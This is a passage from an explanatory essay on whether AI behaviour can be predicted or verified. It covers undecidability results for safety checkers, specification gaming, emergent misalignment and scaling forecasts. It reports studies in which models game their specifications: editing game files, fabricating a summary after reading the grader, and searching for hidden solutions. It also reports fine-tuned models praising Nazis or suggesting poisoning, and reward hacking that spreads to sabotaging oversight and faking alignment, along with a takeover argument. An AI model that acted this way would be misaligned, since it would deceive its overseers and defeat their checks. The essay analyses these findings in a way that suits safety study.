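If a program opens the safe, a recording of its run proves the violation, but a leak can be harder to prove. If the report is shorter for one secret than for the other, the program may have leaked which secret it holds, or it may be slower in that case and about to publish the rest.

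He also shows how to write a safe program that a given checker won't certify. The program searches for a safety certificate for itself from that checker, and opens the safe if it finds one. If the checker never certifies an unsafe program, it can't certify this one, so the search never succeeds and the safe stays shut. We can therefore tell that the program is safe, even though the checker can't. The program is only slightly longer than the checker.

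The theorem assumes that programs can express any computation and have no limit on time or memory. It doesn't show how often real programs cause trouble. When Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, about 1.6 per cent were unsafe, leaving out the few he couldn't classify. Watching each program for eight steps missed up to 30 per cent of the unsafe ones, depending on program length, but watching for 128 steps missed none. These results are reassuring if the danger is an honest mistake, but less so if the assistant knows how the gatekeeper works and is trying to get a harmful program past it.

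### Systems that rewrite themselves

Developers may also want to know whether a system that is safe today will still be safe after it changes its own code. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) describes self-modification as a rule that takes the current program and produces the next one. He assumes, among other things, that the rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one. He then uses Rice's theorem to prove that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the change preserves its status as safe or unsafe.

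He concludes that even if developers know the current program is safe, no algorithm can determine whether the next one will be. This doesn't follow, as his example shows. In the example, the safe programs are those that produce an output for every input, and the rule turns every program into one that produces an output for at most one input. Anyone who knows the rule can therefore predict that the next program will be unsafe. The undecidable question is whether the current program is safe, and he assumes the developers already know that it is.

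Other rules do cause the difficulty he describes. Suppose a safe program only prints a number k, and the rule replaces it with one that runs the kth program in a list of all programs and opens the safe if that program stops. Anyone who could predict the outcome for every k would have solved the halting problem. So there is a limit on predicting systems that may rewrite themselves in any way.

Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the theorem need not apply to a system that can make only a small set of permitted changes. He nevertheless claims that only narrow AI can have a lasting certificate of safety, but his definition of "narrow" would include a system that could do every human job, as long as it never changed what it computes. He also argues that having one general AI supervise another doesn't solve the problem, because the supervisor then needs its own supervisor. His proof assumes that the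 supervisors also rewrite themselves, but developers could use a supervisor that doesn't change.

### Kolmogorov complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have low complexity, because a very short program can print them. For the results of a million coin tosses, there is almost certainly no program much shorter than the list itself.

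*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) applies this measure to records containing an AI system's input, its output and the policy it should follow. If a proof system proves only true statements, then for every large enough number n, it can't prove of any specific record that it both complies with the policy and has complexity greater than n. If it could, a short program could search through the system's proofs, find one of this kind and print the record it describes. That program would be a short description of the record, which contradicts the proof that the record's complexity is greater than n. Hasan also assumes that compliant records are plentiful, which ensures that some of them are very complex.

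From this Hasan concludes that no fixed verifier can certify every compliant record above some level of complexity. But the theorem is about proving compliance and complexity together, and compliance alone may be easy to prove. Suppose the policy for a car is to drive below 30 km/h, and a record contains a million random digits from its sensors and a speed of 20. Comparing 20 with 30 proves that the car complied. It would be much harder to prove that no short program prints the digits, but checking compliance doesn't require that proof. As a remedy, Hasan proposes attaching a proof of compliance to each output, which would be impossible if compliance itself were unprovable.

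### A proof about one program

The theorems about halting and harm rule out a method that works for every program, but developers usually want to know about one program. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from CSER, a research centre at the University of Cambridge, compares this to mathematics. No procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but we can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Similarly, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is completely predictable. Engineers can also design a program to make its properties easier to prove.

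Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this objection, arguing that methods for restricted classes of programs won't help because a superintelligence would use a language that can express any computation and take the state of the world as its input. CSER answers that engineers could design an AI not to run arbitrary programs. A person with pencil and paper can also carry out any computation, but we can often predict what people will do because they act for reasons.

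CSER is right about this, and even a system that runs arbitrary programs may have provable safety properties. For example, if a computer runs any program a customer sends but has no connection to a safe, we may be unable to predict what it will compute, but we can be sure that it won't open the safe.

This objection shows that a proof is possible for some programs, but it doesn't show that anyone can find one for a highly capable AI. Developers don't write a trained network's weights with a proof in mind, and CSER accepts that complex programs can have unintended consequences that are hard to predict in practice. Coding assistants also run programs that nobody has seen before, so their developers face the general problem even if they care about only one system.

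People already trust a lot of software without proof. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, an earlier version of their paper, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) point out that nobody has proved that opening an app on a phone won't start a nuclear war, but we still use phones. They doubt that the same practical confidence would be justified for a superintelligence. That seems reasonable, but the reason is what such a system might be able to do, not the theorem, which applies equally to phones.

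### Finite computers and time limits

Turing's proof allows programs unlimited time and memory, but real computers have neither. A computer with m bits of memory can be in at most 2ᵐ states. If it receives no new input and returns to an earlier state, it will repeat itself forever. We can therefore find out whether it will ever take a given action by watching it for 2ᵐ steps. But even with only 1,000 bits (125 bytes) of memory, that means about 10³⁰¹ steps, which is too many to run in practice.

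A time limit also makes the question decidable. To find out whether a program opens the safe within an hour, we can run a copy for an hour with the safe disconnected. Pérez-Acle shows that no checker that is much faster than this can always be right. For any such checker, someone can write a program that runs the checker on its own code, then uses the remaining time to do the opposite of what the checker predicts.

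*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) proposes building AI systems that always stop. A basic neural network already stops, because it performs a fixed number of calculations for each input. If its input has L bits, developers could in principle check its output for all 2ᴸ possible inputs, but this would take far too long unless L is very small.

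They also suggest a less demanding method, in which a second program judges each output before release and replaces any bad output with a harmless one. This guarantees that every released output meets the judge's standard, but somebody still has to write a judge that can recognise bad outputs. The guarantee can also fail when an agent uses the model repeatedly. In an earlier version of the paper, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) explain that each answer may be finite while the loop around the model runs forever, so a judge that waits for the agent's final result may never receive one. They would limit the number of steps, but acknowledge that a system guaranteed to stop is not necessarily aligned.

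Gumbau Mezquita replies that no algorithm can decide whether a safety property holds on every possible finite computer. This is true if the computers can be of any size. But if a company limits its system to a certain amount of memory, there are only finitely many configurations to check. The difficulty is then the enormous time needed to check them.

### The cost of accepting only provable systems

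A checker can avoid mistakes if it is free to answer "unknown". The verifier for eBPF, a technology for adding small programs to the core of an operating system, accepts only programs it can prove safe and rejects the rest. Alfonseca and colleagues write that anyone deciding whether a machine is harmful must accept some rate of error, however small. With a checker like eBPF's, all of those errors can be refusals of safe programs.

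These refusals may be common. In one experiment, Pérez-Acle ran all 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions in a small language. Methods that never gave a wrong answer could certify 98.2 per cent of them for the rule about the safe. For the rule about secrets, such methods could certify only 42.6 per cent of the programs whose true status he could establish. In another experiment, he used a very simple test that accepted a program only if it contained no instruction to open the safe. The test accepted 71.9 per cent of the safe programs with three internal states, but only 47.3 per cent of those with five.

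For a small add-on program, a wrongful refusal is a nuisance, and the programmer can often rewrite the code so that the checker accepts it. For a general assistant, wrongful refusals could block much of the work that customers want. Alfonseca and colleagues think a superintelligence restricted to provable programs couldn't help with epidemics, poverty or climate change. They may be right that the restrictions would be severe, but they don't prove it, because helping with an epidemic requires solving many hard problems but doesn't require running every possible program.

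Developers can also control what a program does while it runs. If opening the safe requires a particular command, they can block that command without predicting whether the program will try it. This works well for harms that someone can specify in advance. The harmful operation in Alfonseca and colleagues' proof is a single instruction, which engineers could leave out. But real harm can depend on how a command is used, since the same command to send an email may deliver an invoice or a blackmail threat.

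Pérez-Acle suggests requiring a program to do something visible, such as publishing a signed statement before it acts. Nothing the program does later can undo that evidence, but it can still do harm after publishing the right statement. *Impossibility Results in AI* concludes that logical limits of this kind rule out only 100 per cent guarantees of security. Developers can still aim for a high level of security short of that, although the theorems don't show how close to 100 per cent they will get.

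### Computational irreducibility

*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI* (2026) claims that sufficiently powerful AI will show "undecidable and irreducible behavior". Undecidability and irreducibility are different obstacles. The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if the only way to learn its outcome is to go through essentially all the steps.

Finding the day of the week a million days from now is reducible, because we can divide by seven instead of counting the days. But there may be no quicker way to find out what a program's memory will contain after a billion steps than to run it for a billion steps. The question is still decidable, since anyone who runs the program will get the answer. With an undecidable question, no single method gives the right answer in every case, however long we wait.

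Wolfram suggested that irreducibility explains why people find complex systems so hard to model. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld used cellular automata to test how much irreducibility limits prediction. A simple cellular automaton is a row of black and white cells that all update at once by a fixed rule. Under rule 110, for example, a white cell turns black if the cell to its right is black, and a black cell turns white only if both its neighbours are black. Rule 110 can produce very complicated patterns, and with the right starting row it can carry out any computation.

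Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped neighbouring cells into blocks, replaced each block with a single cell, and looked for a new rule that described how the blocks changed. *Interdisciplinarity in Socio-economics, mathematical analysis and predictability of complex systems* (2008) explains how to test such a rule. If the rule is correct, running the original automaton and then grouping the cells gives the same result as grouping the cells first and then applying the new rule. For rule 110, Israeli and Goldenfeld found a much simpler rule that made the blocks predictable.

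Physicists routinely rely on this kind of simplification. *Prediction* (2010) gives the example of an office containing roughly 10²⁵ air molecules. Their individual paths become unpredictable after a few collisions, but we can still predict the temperature of the room quite well.

The simpler, predictable description of rule 110 can't preserve the answer to every halting question that someone might encode in the original cells, because someone could then use it to solve the halting problem. Likewise, a simpler description of an AI system would help its developers only if it kept the details that matter to them.

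## Goals that lead to results nobody intended

Deep Blue's engineers wrote its goal themselves, and winning at chess was exactly what they wanted. Other developers may write a goal without knowing which action best satisfies it, or train a system without knowing which goal, if any, the training has given it.

### An option missing from the designer's list

Suppose a company wants an AI assistant to solve its customers' problems. The designer has no direct measure of solved problems, so she uses tickets, the records that the help desk opens for each request:

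score = tickets closed per hour − 2 × complaints per hour

She thinks of three ways the assistant might work and estimates the results of each. The last row of the table shows a fourth way, which she has not thought of.

| Way of working | Tickets closed | Complaints | Score | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send stock replies | 10 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Pass hard cases to a person | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
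| Work through every case | 8 | 0.5 | 7 | 7 |
| File complaints as new tickets and close everything unread | 60 | 0 | 60 | 0 |

Among the three options on her list, those that solve more problems score higher, so the formula looks sound. But an assistant that finds the fourth option will strongly prefer it, and will then help nobody.

Yudkowsky calls this an unforeseen maximum. His Arbital entry of that name describes a designer who considers some options and sees that X scores highest and is also good. She concludes that a system built to maximise the score will do X. She is wrong if the system can also choose X′, an option she never considered that scores higher than X.

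An unforeseen maximum exists in the scoring rule whether or not any system finds it. Specification gaming is the behavior of a system that exploits such a rule. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) defines it as an action that scores highly but that the developers or users did not intend. The action does not need to have the highest possible score.

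Experts can also miss unintended results of the goals they propose. At a conference in 2009, the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that an AI should maximise its gains in compression, meaning how much it shortens its description of what it observes. He expected this to motivate science and art, since finding a law of nature lets one describe many observations briefly. In the question session, Yudkowsky suggested that the AI could make such gains more easily by building a device that encrypts long runs of ones and zeros, so that they look random, and then reveals the key. Each time it revealed a key, the AI could very briefly describe data that had seemed impossible to compress.

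Schmidhuber did not foresee this option, but someone else in the room did within minutes, so it was foreseeable. Yudkowsky thinks people miss such options because they search for normal plans that they would like themselves. Someone whose job is to cheat the score may therefore find loopholes that its designer can't see.

### Why more search finds more loopholes

Suppose one in every 1,000 ways of doing a task exploits a loophole to score higher than the best honest way. A system tries ways at random and keeps the one with the highest score. If it tries 10, it has about a 1 per cent chance of finding a loophole. With 100 tries the chance is 9.5 per cent, with 1,000 it is 63 per cent, and with 10,000 it is over 99.99 per cent. So a designer who tests a weak version that makes few tries, and sees only honest work, has learned little about how a stronger version that makes many will behave.

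Real systems don't search at random, and a longer search also finds better legitimate methods. If no loophole scores higher than these, searching for longer does no harm. The arithmetic applies only when the score ranks some options differently than the designer would.

She could forbid the assistant to file complaints as tickets, but it might then ask each customer pointless questions until they give up, and close the ticket for lack of a reply. If this closes 30 tickets an hour and causes two complaints, it scores 26, far above the 7 for careful work. Yudkowsky expects this pattern in general, because the next-best option after a ban is often very similar to the banned one. He prefers to let a system choose only among kinds of plan that people have approved. He also discusses systems that stop at a good enough score, but warns that this alone is not sufficient. An assistant that accepts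 the first option scoring at least 7 might work through every case or close everything unread.

### Documented cases

Researchers have collected such stories for years. Joel Lehman and colleagues gathered them from people who evolve digital creatures in simulations. In one, creatures selected for speed grew tall and fell over instead of learning to walk. In 2020, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues published a similar collection about systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and training strengthens those that score well. These collections show that specification gaming is old and takes many forms, but not how common it is, because people rarely write up runs in which nothing odd happened.

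More recent studies measure how often AI models pursue a goal in unintended ways. *Winning at All Cost* (2025) gave language models a small game and access to the files that ran it, so a model could edit the files instead of playing. OpenAI's o3-mini did this in 37.1 per cent of its actions, and the older o1 in 17.5 per cent. The instructions had a large effect. Under a prompt labelled "creative", 80 per cent of o3-mini's actions were edits, but under a blank prompt it made only legitimate moves, so a developer who had tested only the blank prompt would have predicted no cheating.

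Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues built eight settings to test whether models game their specifications, five of which don't involve coding. In one, a model handles customer service and must send every customer a link for rating its work. The researchers measured whether it left the link out more often for rude customers than for friendly ones. In another, the model must complete a set of written tasks, but the file for one task is empty. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 noticed that the article it had to summarise was missing, read the scoring program, saw that it checked only the format, and made up a summary. Every model they tested gamed the specification at least sometimes in most of the settings.

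They also compared four pairs of models. In each pair, developers had produced the second model by training the first with reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. The second model gamed specifications more often in every pair, by 32 to 170 per cent. The average rise was 301 per cent in the coding settings and 43 per cent in the others, perhaps because much of the training consisted of coding. *SpecBench* (2026) cites another benchmark on which such training raised the rate from 0.6 to 13.9 per cent.

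Longer reasoning increased gaming less than the arithmetic about search might suggest. All six models gamed more at high effort than at low effort, but for three of them the difference was within the margin of error, and every model had at least one setting where more reasoning reduced gaming. Longer reasoning gives a model more chances to find a loophole, but also to reject it. Telling models not to exploit particular features of the setting, or giving them a way to abandon the task, greatly reduced gaming but did not eliminate it.

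Coding agents can also look for the answer instead of working it out. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave models 20 hard repair tasks from large public software projects, after removing every later version that might contain the solution and cutting off the internet. Nearly every model still searched for the solution in some runs. The models usually began by working on the repair and, when stuck, searched the project's history, then its hidden storage, and in some cases the rest of the disk. Gui attributes this to earlier training in which the answers had leaked, so searching for them earned rewards.

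That explanation is plausible, but the study observed only finished models, so it could not test the explanation. Some of the searches may also have been innocent. For example, Gui puts listing the installed packages in the most serious category, though a programmer might have good reason to do this when fixing an installation fault. The study is small and has one author. Even so, developers can learn from it that closing a loophole doesn't remove a model's habit of looking for them.

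### Several goals can fit the same training data

In all these cases, people could read the scoring rule, even if they couldn't foresee how to exploit it. Developers know less about what a trained model has learned to pursue. The best-known illustration is a story Yudkowsky told in his 2008 essay *Magical Categories*, with a warning that it may not be true. The US Army wanted a neural network to detect camouflaged tanks. Researchers took 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone, and trained the network on half of each. It sorted the other 100 photographs perfectly, but did no better than chance in the Pentagon's tests. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

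The story about a neural network trained to detect tanks is probably untrue. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects many versions, which disagree about whether the network had instead learned to detect the weather, the time of day or the way the film was developed. It traces the story to a question that Edward Fredkin probably asked at a conference in the 1960s about what a network might have learned, and recommends using real examples in place of the story.

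The reasoning doesn't depend on the story. If every photograph of a tank was taken under cloud and every photograph of empty forest in sun, the rules "say yes to tanks" and "say yes to clouds" give identical answers for all 200 photographs. Holding back half of them for a test can't distinguish the rules, because both halves contain the same coincidence. A photograph of a tank in sunshine would distinguish them, but someone has to think of taking one.

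Even for tiny pictures, an enormous number of rules can fit the same labels. A black-and-white picture of three by three squares can take 2⁹ = 512 forms. A rule assigns yes or no to each form, so there are 2⁵¹² possible rules. Labelling 100 of the forms still leaves 2⁴¹² rules, or about 10¹²⁴, that fit every label. Which of these a network learns depends on its inductive bias, meaning the kinds of pattern its design and training favour.

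### Hibbard's reply

The computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed in 2001 that machines should first learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language. Developers would then build this learned recognition into more intelligent machines as their basic motive. Yudkowsky used the tank story to argue against this, and asked whether such a machine would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces.

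In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) answered that the objection contradicts itself because it assumes a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but not intelligent enough to tell a smiley from a human face, a distinction even simple networks can learn. He also complained that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning, a general framework, with one type of network.

In an email, Yudkowsky (2006) replied that a network the size of a galaxy could have learned the same wrong rule from the army's photographs. The result looks foolish only to someone who knows what the programmers wanted. The code determines what the machine does, so the machine doesn't check the code against their wishes and reject it if the two differ. Early in training, the machine can't make molecular smileys, so nobody can mark them as wrong.

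Hibbard is right that a very capable system could tell the two apart, but that ability doesn't determine which one it pursues. Gui found that some models recognised that they were in a test but kept looking for the answers, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 summarised an article despite recognising that it was missing.

Hibbard's later proposal, from 2004, deals with part of the problem. People would keep correcting the machine's idea of happiness as the world changed, using their agreement to label new cases. This works as long as people can still correct the machine and it doesn't find an easier way to obtain their agreement. In a response printed with Yudkowsky's 2012 chapter *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Colin Allen wrote that repeating the tank story "hardly enlightens". He pointed out that engineers repeatedly test and refine their work, and complained that Yudkowsky jumped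 straight to superhuman AI without explaining how it would come about.

### Emergent misalignment

A real and much stranger case came from Jan Betley and colleagues at Truthful AI, a nonprofit research organisation. They posted their paper in February 2025 and have since published it. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), they collected 6,000 requests for code, each with an answer that contained a security flaw. The data included no statement that the code was insecure. They used it to fine-tune GPT-4o, which means training the finished model further on a small, specialised set of examples.

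The model then wrote insecure code, as the researchers expected, but it also praised the Nazis, wrote that AI should enslave humans, and suggested that a user who was tired of her husband feed him muffins made with antifreeze. It gave clearly misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time on a selection of questions unrelated to code, and 5.9 per cent of the time on a larger set. The original GPT-4o almost never did. GPT-3.5 Turbo showed the effect at lower rates, and GPT-4o mini showed it only when the researchers asked for code. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect also appeared in open models, most strongly in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

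Comparison models helped to narrow down the cause. Training on secure code had no such effect, and training on insecure code that users had requested for teaching purposes had none in the original tests. The teaching code was just as flawed, so the flaws alone did not explain the change. It seemed to matter what kind of assistant would write such code for an unsuspecting user.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI by training models on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o suggested ideas such as robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Rewarding o3-mini for wrong answers during reinforcement learning also produced the effect. Inside GPT-4o, the researchers found patterns of activity that they call "persona" features,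 including one linked to toxic characters. Strengthening this feature made a normal model misbehave, and weakening it made a misaligned model behave better. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. They then searched a million web documents from a public collection for training language models and found that the text linked to these features included recurring stories about villains and domination.

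The rates are much less certain than the effect itself. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) found rates of 26.8 per cent after training on medical data, 34.5 per cent after financial data and 27.3 per cent after sports data. But *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that the rate for the same answers can change substantially depending on which program grades them and the threshold for counting an answer as bad. The usual measure also doesn't distinguish malice from a general loss of ability.

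*Position* (2026), which calls for stronger evidence in this field, fine-tuned models on harmless data about aesthetic and scatological preferences. By the usual criterion, 5.88 and 4.52 per cent of the coherent answers were misaligned. The paper compares these rates with 4.01 per cent in another group's work with bad code. A rate of about 5 per cent may therefore be weak evidence that the training data was malicious. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that the misalignment was sensitive to small features of the data. A few good examples seemed to remove it almost at once, but most of this improvement disappeared when the researchers evened out the length of the answers.

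### Whether anyone could have predicted it

Betley told Quanta that the discovery was "a totally accidental finding". The team had been studying whether models can describe their own tendencies. When the researchers asked the fine-tuned model to rate the security of its code, it gave itself 15 out of 100, and it rated its alignment at 40. They looked for wider misbehaviour only after getting these scores. The model refused to give them a napalm recipe, but it gave alarming answers to harmless questions, such as what to do when bored.

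Intelligibberish's *Why Teaching AI One Bad Trick Makes It Broadly Evil* (2026) mentions a pre-registered survey in which AI experts failed to predict this result. The account is second-hand and comes from a minor website, and how much the survey shows depends on how many experts took part and what exactly they had to predict.

Later work suggests that the effect, though unforeseen, was partly foreseeable. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal activity on the test questions before narrow fine-tuning to predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) treats the effect as ordinary generalisation, which researchers should study through the training data. But to use these methods in 2024, researchers would first have had to suspect that training on insecure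 code might affect answers about boredom.

### Repairs that hide the problem

Wang and colleagues found that about 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment that insecure code had caused. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) then showed that misalignment can seem to be suppressed but still appear in some contexts. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20 per cent of which were for fish dishes containing poison. The rest were safe and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but when a user complained of being bored on a fishing trip rather than a road trip, 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned.

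In another experiment, the researchers mixed insecure code with good conversations. GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers to the standard questions stayed below 0.4 per cent with up to 90 per cent insecure code in the mixture. When an instruction asked for answers formatted as code, the rate was 22.3 per cent with only 20 per cent insecure code. Further training on 10,000 good conversations also left some models that passed the standard test but failed when the prompt resembled code. Training on insecure code for teaching, which the original study had taken to be harmless, had the same effect.

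This is the tank problem again, in a model that developers might release. "Behave well" and "behave well unless the question looks like code" produce the same answers to every question in the standard test. Developers can test for such cues if they know which bad examples were in the training data. If they don't know the bad examples were there, they may have no reason to include a test question that mentions fish.

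### Rewarded cheating and wider misbehaviour

Fine-tuning on deliberately bad examples is artificial, but reward hacking, the usual name for specification gaming during training, occurs in ordinary development. In late 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied whether rewarding a model for it causes wider harm. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues cite this work as evidence that it can, through effects such as sabotaging code and oversight or pretending to be aligned. Wang and colleagues report a milder result, in which reward hacking on real coding tasks made their model more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight but did not produce the broad malice that training on bad advice did.

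One remedy is inoculation prompting, in which developers add a statement to the training prompt that permits the bad behaviour, for instance that exploiting the tests is allowed on this task. A model that then exploits them is following its instructions, so developers hope it won't also learn to be an assistant that breaks rules. According to Dubiński and colleagues, Anthropic has used this method in training its production models.

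In their own experiments, inoculation removed misalignment on the standard questions, but the inoculating statement could bring it back, and so could statements of a similar form with the opposite meaning. Training on answers the model had written itself, which is closer to Anthropic's practice, reduced this problem but didn't eliminate it. They also report that MacDiarmid and colleagues found that misalignment persisted in certain contexts after a further round of training on human ratings. Developers can therefore make the spread of bad habits less likely, but finding no misalignment on familiar questions doesn't show that they have prevented it.

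### Yudkowsky and Soares's argument

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that training will not give a superintelligence the goals its developers aim for, and that the result will be human extinction. The argument needs roughly these premises:

1. Developers don't write a model's goals. They reward behaviour in the training cases and get whatever goals the training produces.
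2. Many different goals lead to the same behaviour in those cases.
3. Training does not reliably pick out the intended goal from among them.
4. A superintelligence will have options that never came up in training, and there it will follow the goal it really has.
5. Most such goals, pursued with that much power, leave no room for people.
6. By the time the difference shows, people will be unable to correct it.

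They compare training with natural selection, which favoured ancestors who liked sweet, energy-rich food but produced people who make sweeteners with no energy in them. MIRI, the research institute where they both work, argues more generally that intelligence can serve almost any goal, so AI systems are "not automatically nice", and that deep technical obstacles make it hard to aim them at the right goal.

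The first two premises are well supported, but the third is much harder to judge. A model may still learn the intended goal even though many others fit the training data, just as a network can learn to sort pictures even though 10¹²⁴ rules fit 100 small ones. Networks often generalise as their developers hoped, because inductive bias heavily favours some rules. Unlike natural selection, developers can also choose examples with a purpose, inspect the results and train again.

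Emergent misalignment is evidence both for and against the view that designers can foresee what their AI will do. The researchers failed to foresee how their training would generalise, but the model began to resemble a familiar villain rather than acquiring a random, alien goal. Sara Hooker of the AI company Cohere told Quanta that models seem at some level to separate good things from bad. If narrow bad examples can bring out a broadly bad character, narrow good examples may do the reverse. That would help developers, though they would still have to check for cues that bring out a different character.

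The poisoned recipes partly support the fourth premise, since the model behaved differently in situations the standard questions didn't cover. The fifth premise relies on instrumental convergence, which gives a reason to expect power-seeking but not a way to predict how strong it would be. The sixth depends on how quickly AI improves. Both also assume that the system pursues one goal consistently enough, and for long enough, to overcome people's resistance.

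### A consistent wrong goal or a hot mess

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, question that assumption. They ask whether AI systems fail by pursuing a wrong goal or by acting in ways that serve no goal at all. To measure this, they run the same model on the same task at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far a model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how widely its answers scatter around their average. Suppose the correct answer is 0. A model that always answers 5 has a squared bias of 25 and no variance. A model that answers 5 half the time and −5 the other half has no bias and a variance of 25. A model's "error-incoherence" is the share of its error that comes from variance, so it is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

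Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about safety. Errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Even on the same question, longer runs were about as accurate as shorter ones but more scattered. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions and tended to be less coherent on the hardest, though that trend was noisy. The researchers infer that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

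Incoherence here is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when total error falls. If squared bias falls from 16 to 1 and variance from 9 to 4, total error drops from 25 to 5, but incoherence rises from 36 to 80 per cent. Inconsistent answers to a hard science question are also weak evidence about a model's goals, because the model may only be guessing.

Dividing error into bias and variance can also make rare misconduct look incoherent. If a malicious answer scores 1 and an acceptable one scores 0, a fine-tuned model that answers a question maliciously 20 per cent of the time has a squared bias of 0.2² = 0.04 and a variance of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Its error therefore counts as 80 per cent incoherent, even though the fine-tuning has plainly pushed it in one direction. By the same arithmetic, a model that cheated deliberately on one run in 100 would count as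 99 per cent incoherent on that task.

Hägele and colleagues believe that the goals in their tests were well specified, which is the most important limit on their results. They worry that where developers specify a goal badly, the error from the specification will come to dominate as models grow more capable, because the other errors shrink towards zero. Their results are therefore no reason to worry less about the help-desk assistant, which would close tickets unread more reliably as it became more capable. They recommend more research on reward hacking and badly specified goals.

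If a system consistently pursues a wrong goal, developers who identify the goal can predict a good deal about the results. Repeating a test will reproduce the failure if the test includes the circumstances that trigger it. But running several copies and taking the majority answer won't correct the error, because the copies will agree on the wrong answer. A capable system may also work around whatever its developers do to stop it.

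If an AI system's failures are incoherent, nobody can predict which run will go wrong, but developers can estimate how often it happens and plan for it. They can also reduce errors by taking a majority vote. If each run independently gives a bad answer 20 per cent of the time, a majority of five runs does so only about 6 per cent of the time. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging over more answers reduced variance but left bias unchanged. They add that this method is often impractical for agents that act in the world, since an action such as deleting a file can't be repeated and averaged.

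## What developers predicted and what surprised them

Training a large model costs so much that companies want to know beforehand how good it will be. They are very good at predicting its loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next word of a text. They are worse at predicting which skills will come with that loss, and worse still at predicting what an agent will do with those skills when its task goes wrong.

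### Scaling laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that the loss falls along a smooth curve as developers add weights, text and computing power. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted this formula to the results of more than 400 training runs:

L = 1.69 + 406/N⁰·³⁴ + 411/D⁰·²⁸

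Here N is the number of weights and D is the number of word fragments in the training text. The 1.69 is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because people can finish the same sentence in different ways. For a model with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion fragments, the formula gives a loss of 1.94. Making both ten times larger takes about a hundred times as much computing and lowers the loss to 1.81.

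OpenAI used a curve of this kind to predict the final loss of GPT-4, which it released in 2023. According to its technical report, the company based the forecast on models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power, and the forecast was accurate.

The loss is easy to predict partly because it is an average over all the text. Suppose one fragment in 100,000 is the answer to a sum. If the model learns to add, and its loss on those fragments drops from 5 to 0, its average loss falls by only 0.00005, which is too little for a developer watching the curve to notice.

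### The dispute over emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues listed skills that smaller models lacked and larger ones had, such as adding three-digit numbers. Scores stayed near zero or chance over a wide range of sizes and then rose steeply. Anyone who extended the curve from the small models would have predicted that the large ones would fail too.

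Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps often result from how the tests are scored. In one large collection of tests, more than 92 per cent of the supposed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring methods, neither of which gave partial credit. For example, if a model gets each digit of a ten-digit sum right or wrong independently, steady improvement on single digits can look like a sudden jump when only a fully correct answer counts.

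| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

The model improves steadily from row to row, but somebody who marks only whole answers sees almost nothing and then a rapid rise.

This explains many of the jumps, but developers still can't ignore them, because an answer often has to be entirely right to be useful. A program with one wrong line may not run at all. The explanation also helps developers make predictions only if they chose a measure with partial credit before training the large model. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found that performance on some tasks began to improve only once the loss fell below a certain level, even with partial credit.

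The dispute matters less now because much of the recent improvement in coding and reasoning comes from reinforcement learning and from letting models work longer on each problem. Curves that predict a model's loss on ordinary text don't cover either method.

### Forecasts of test scores

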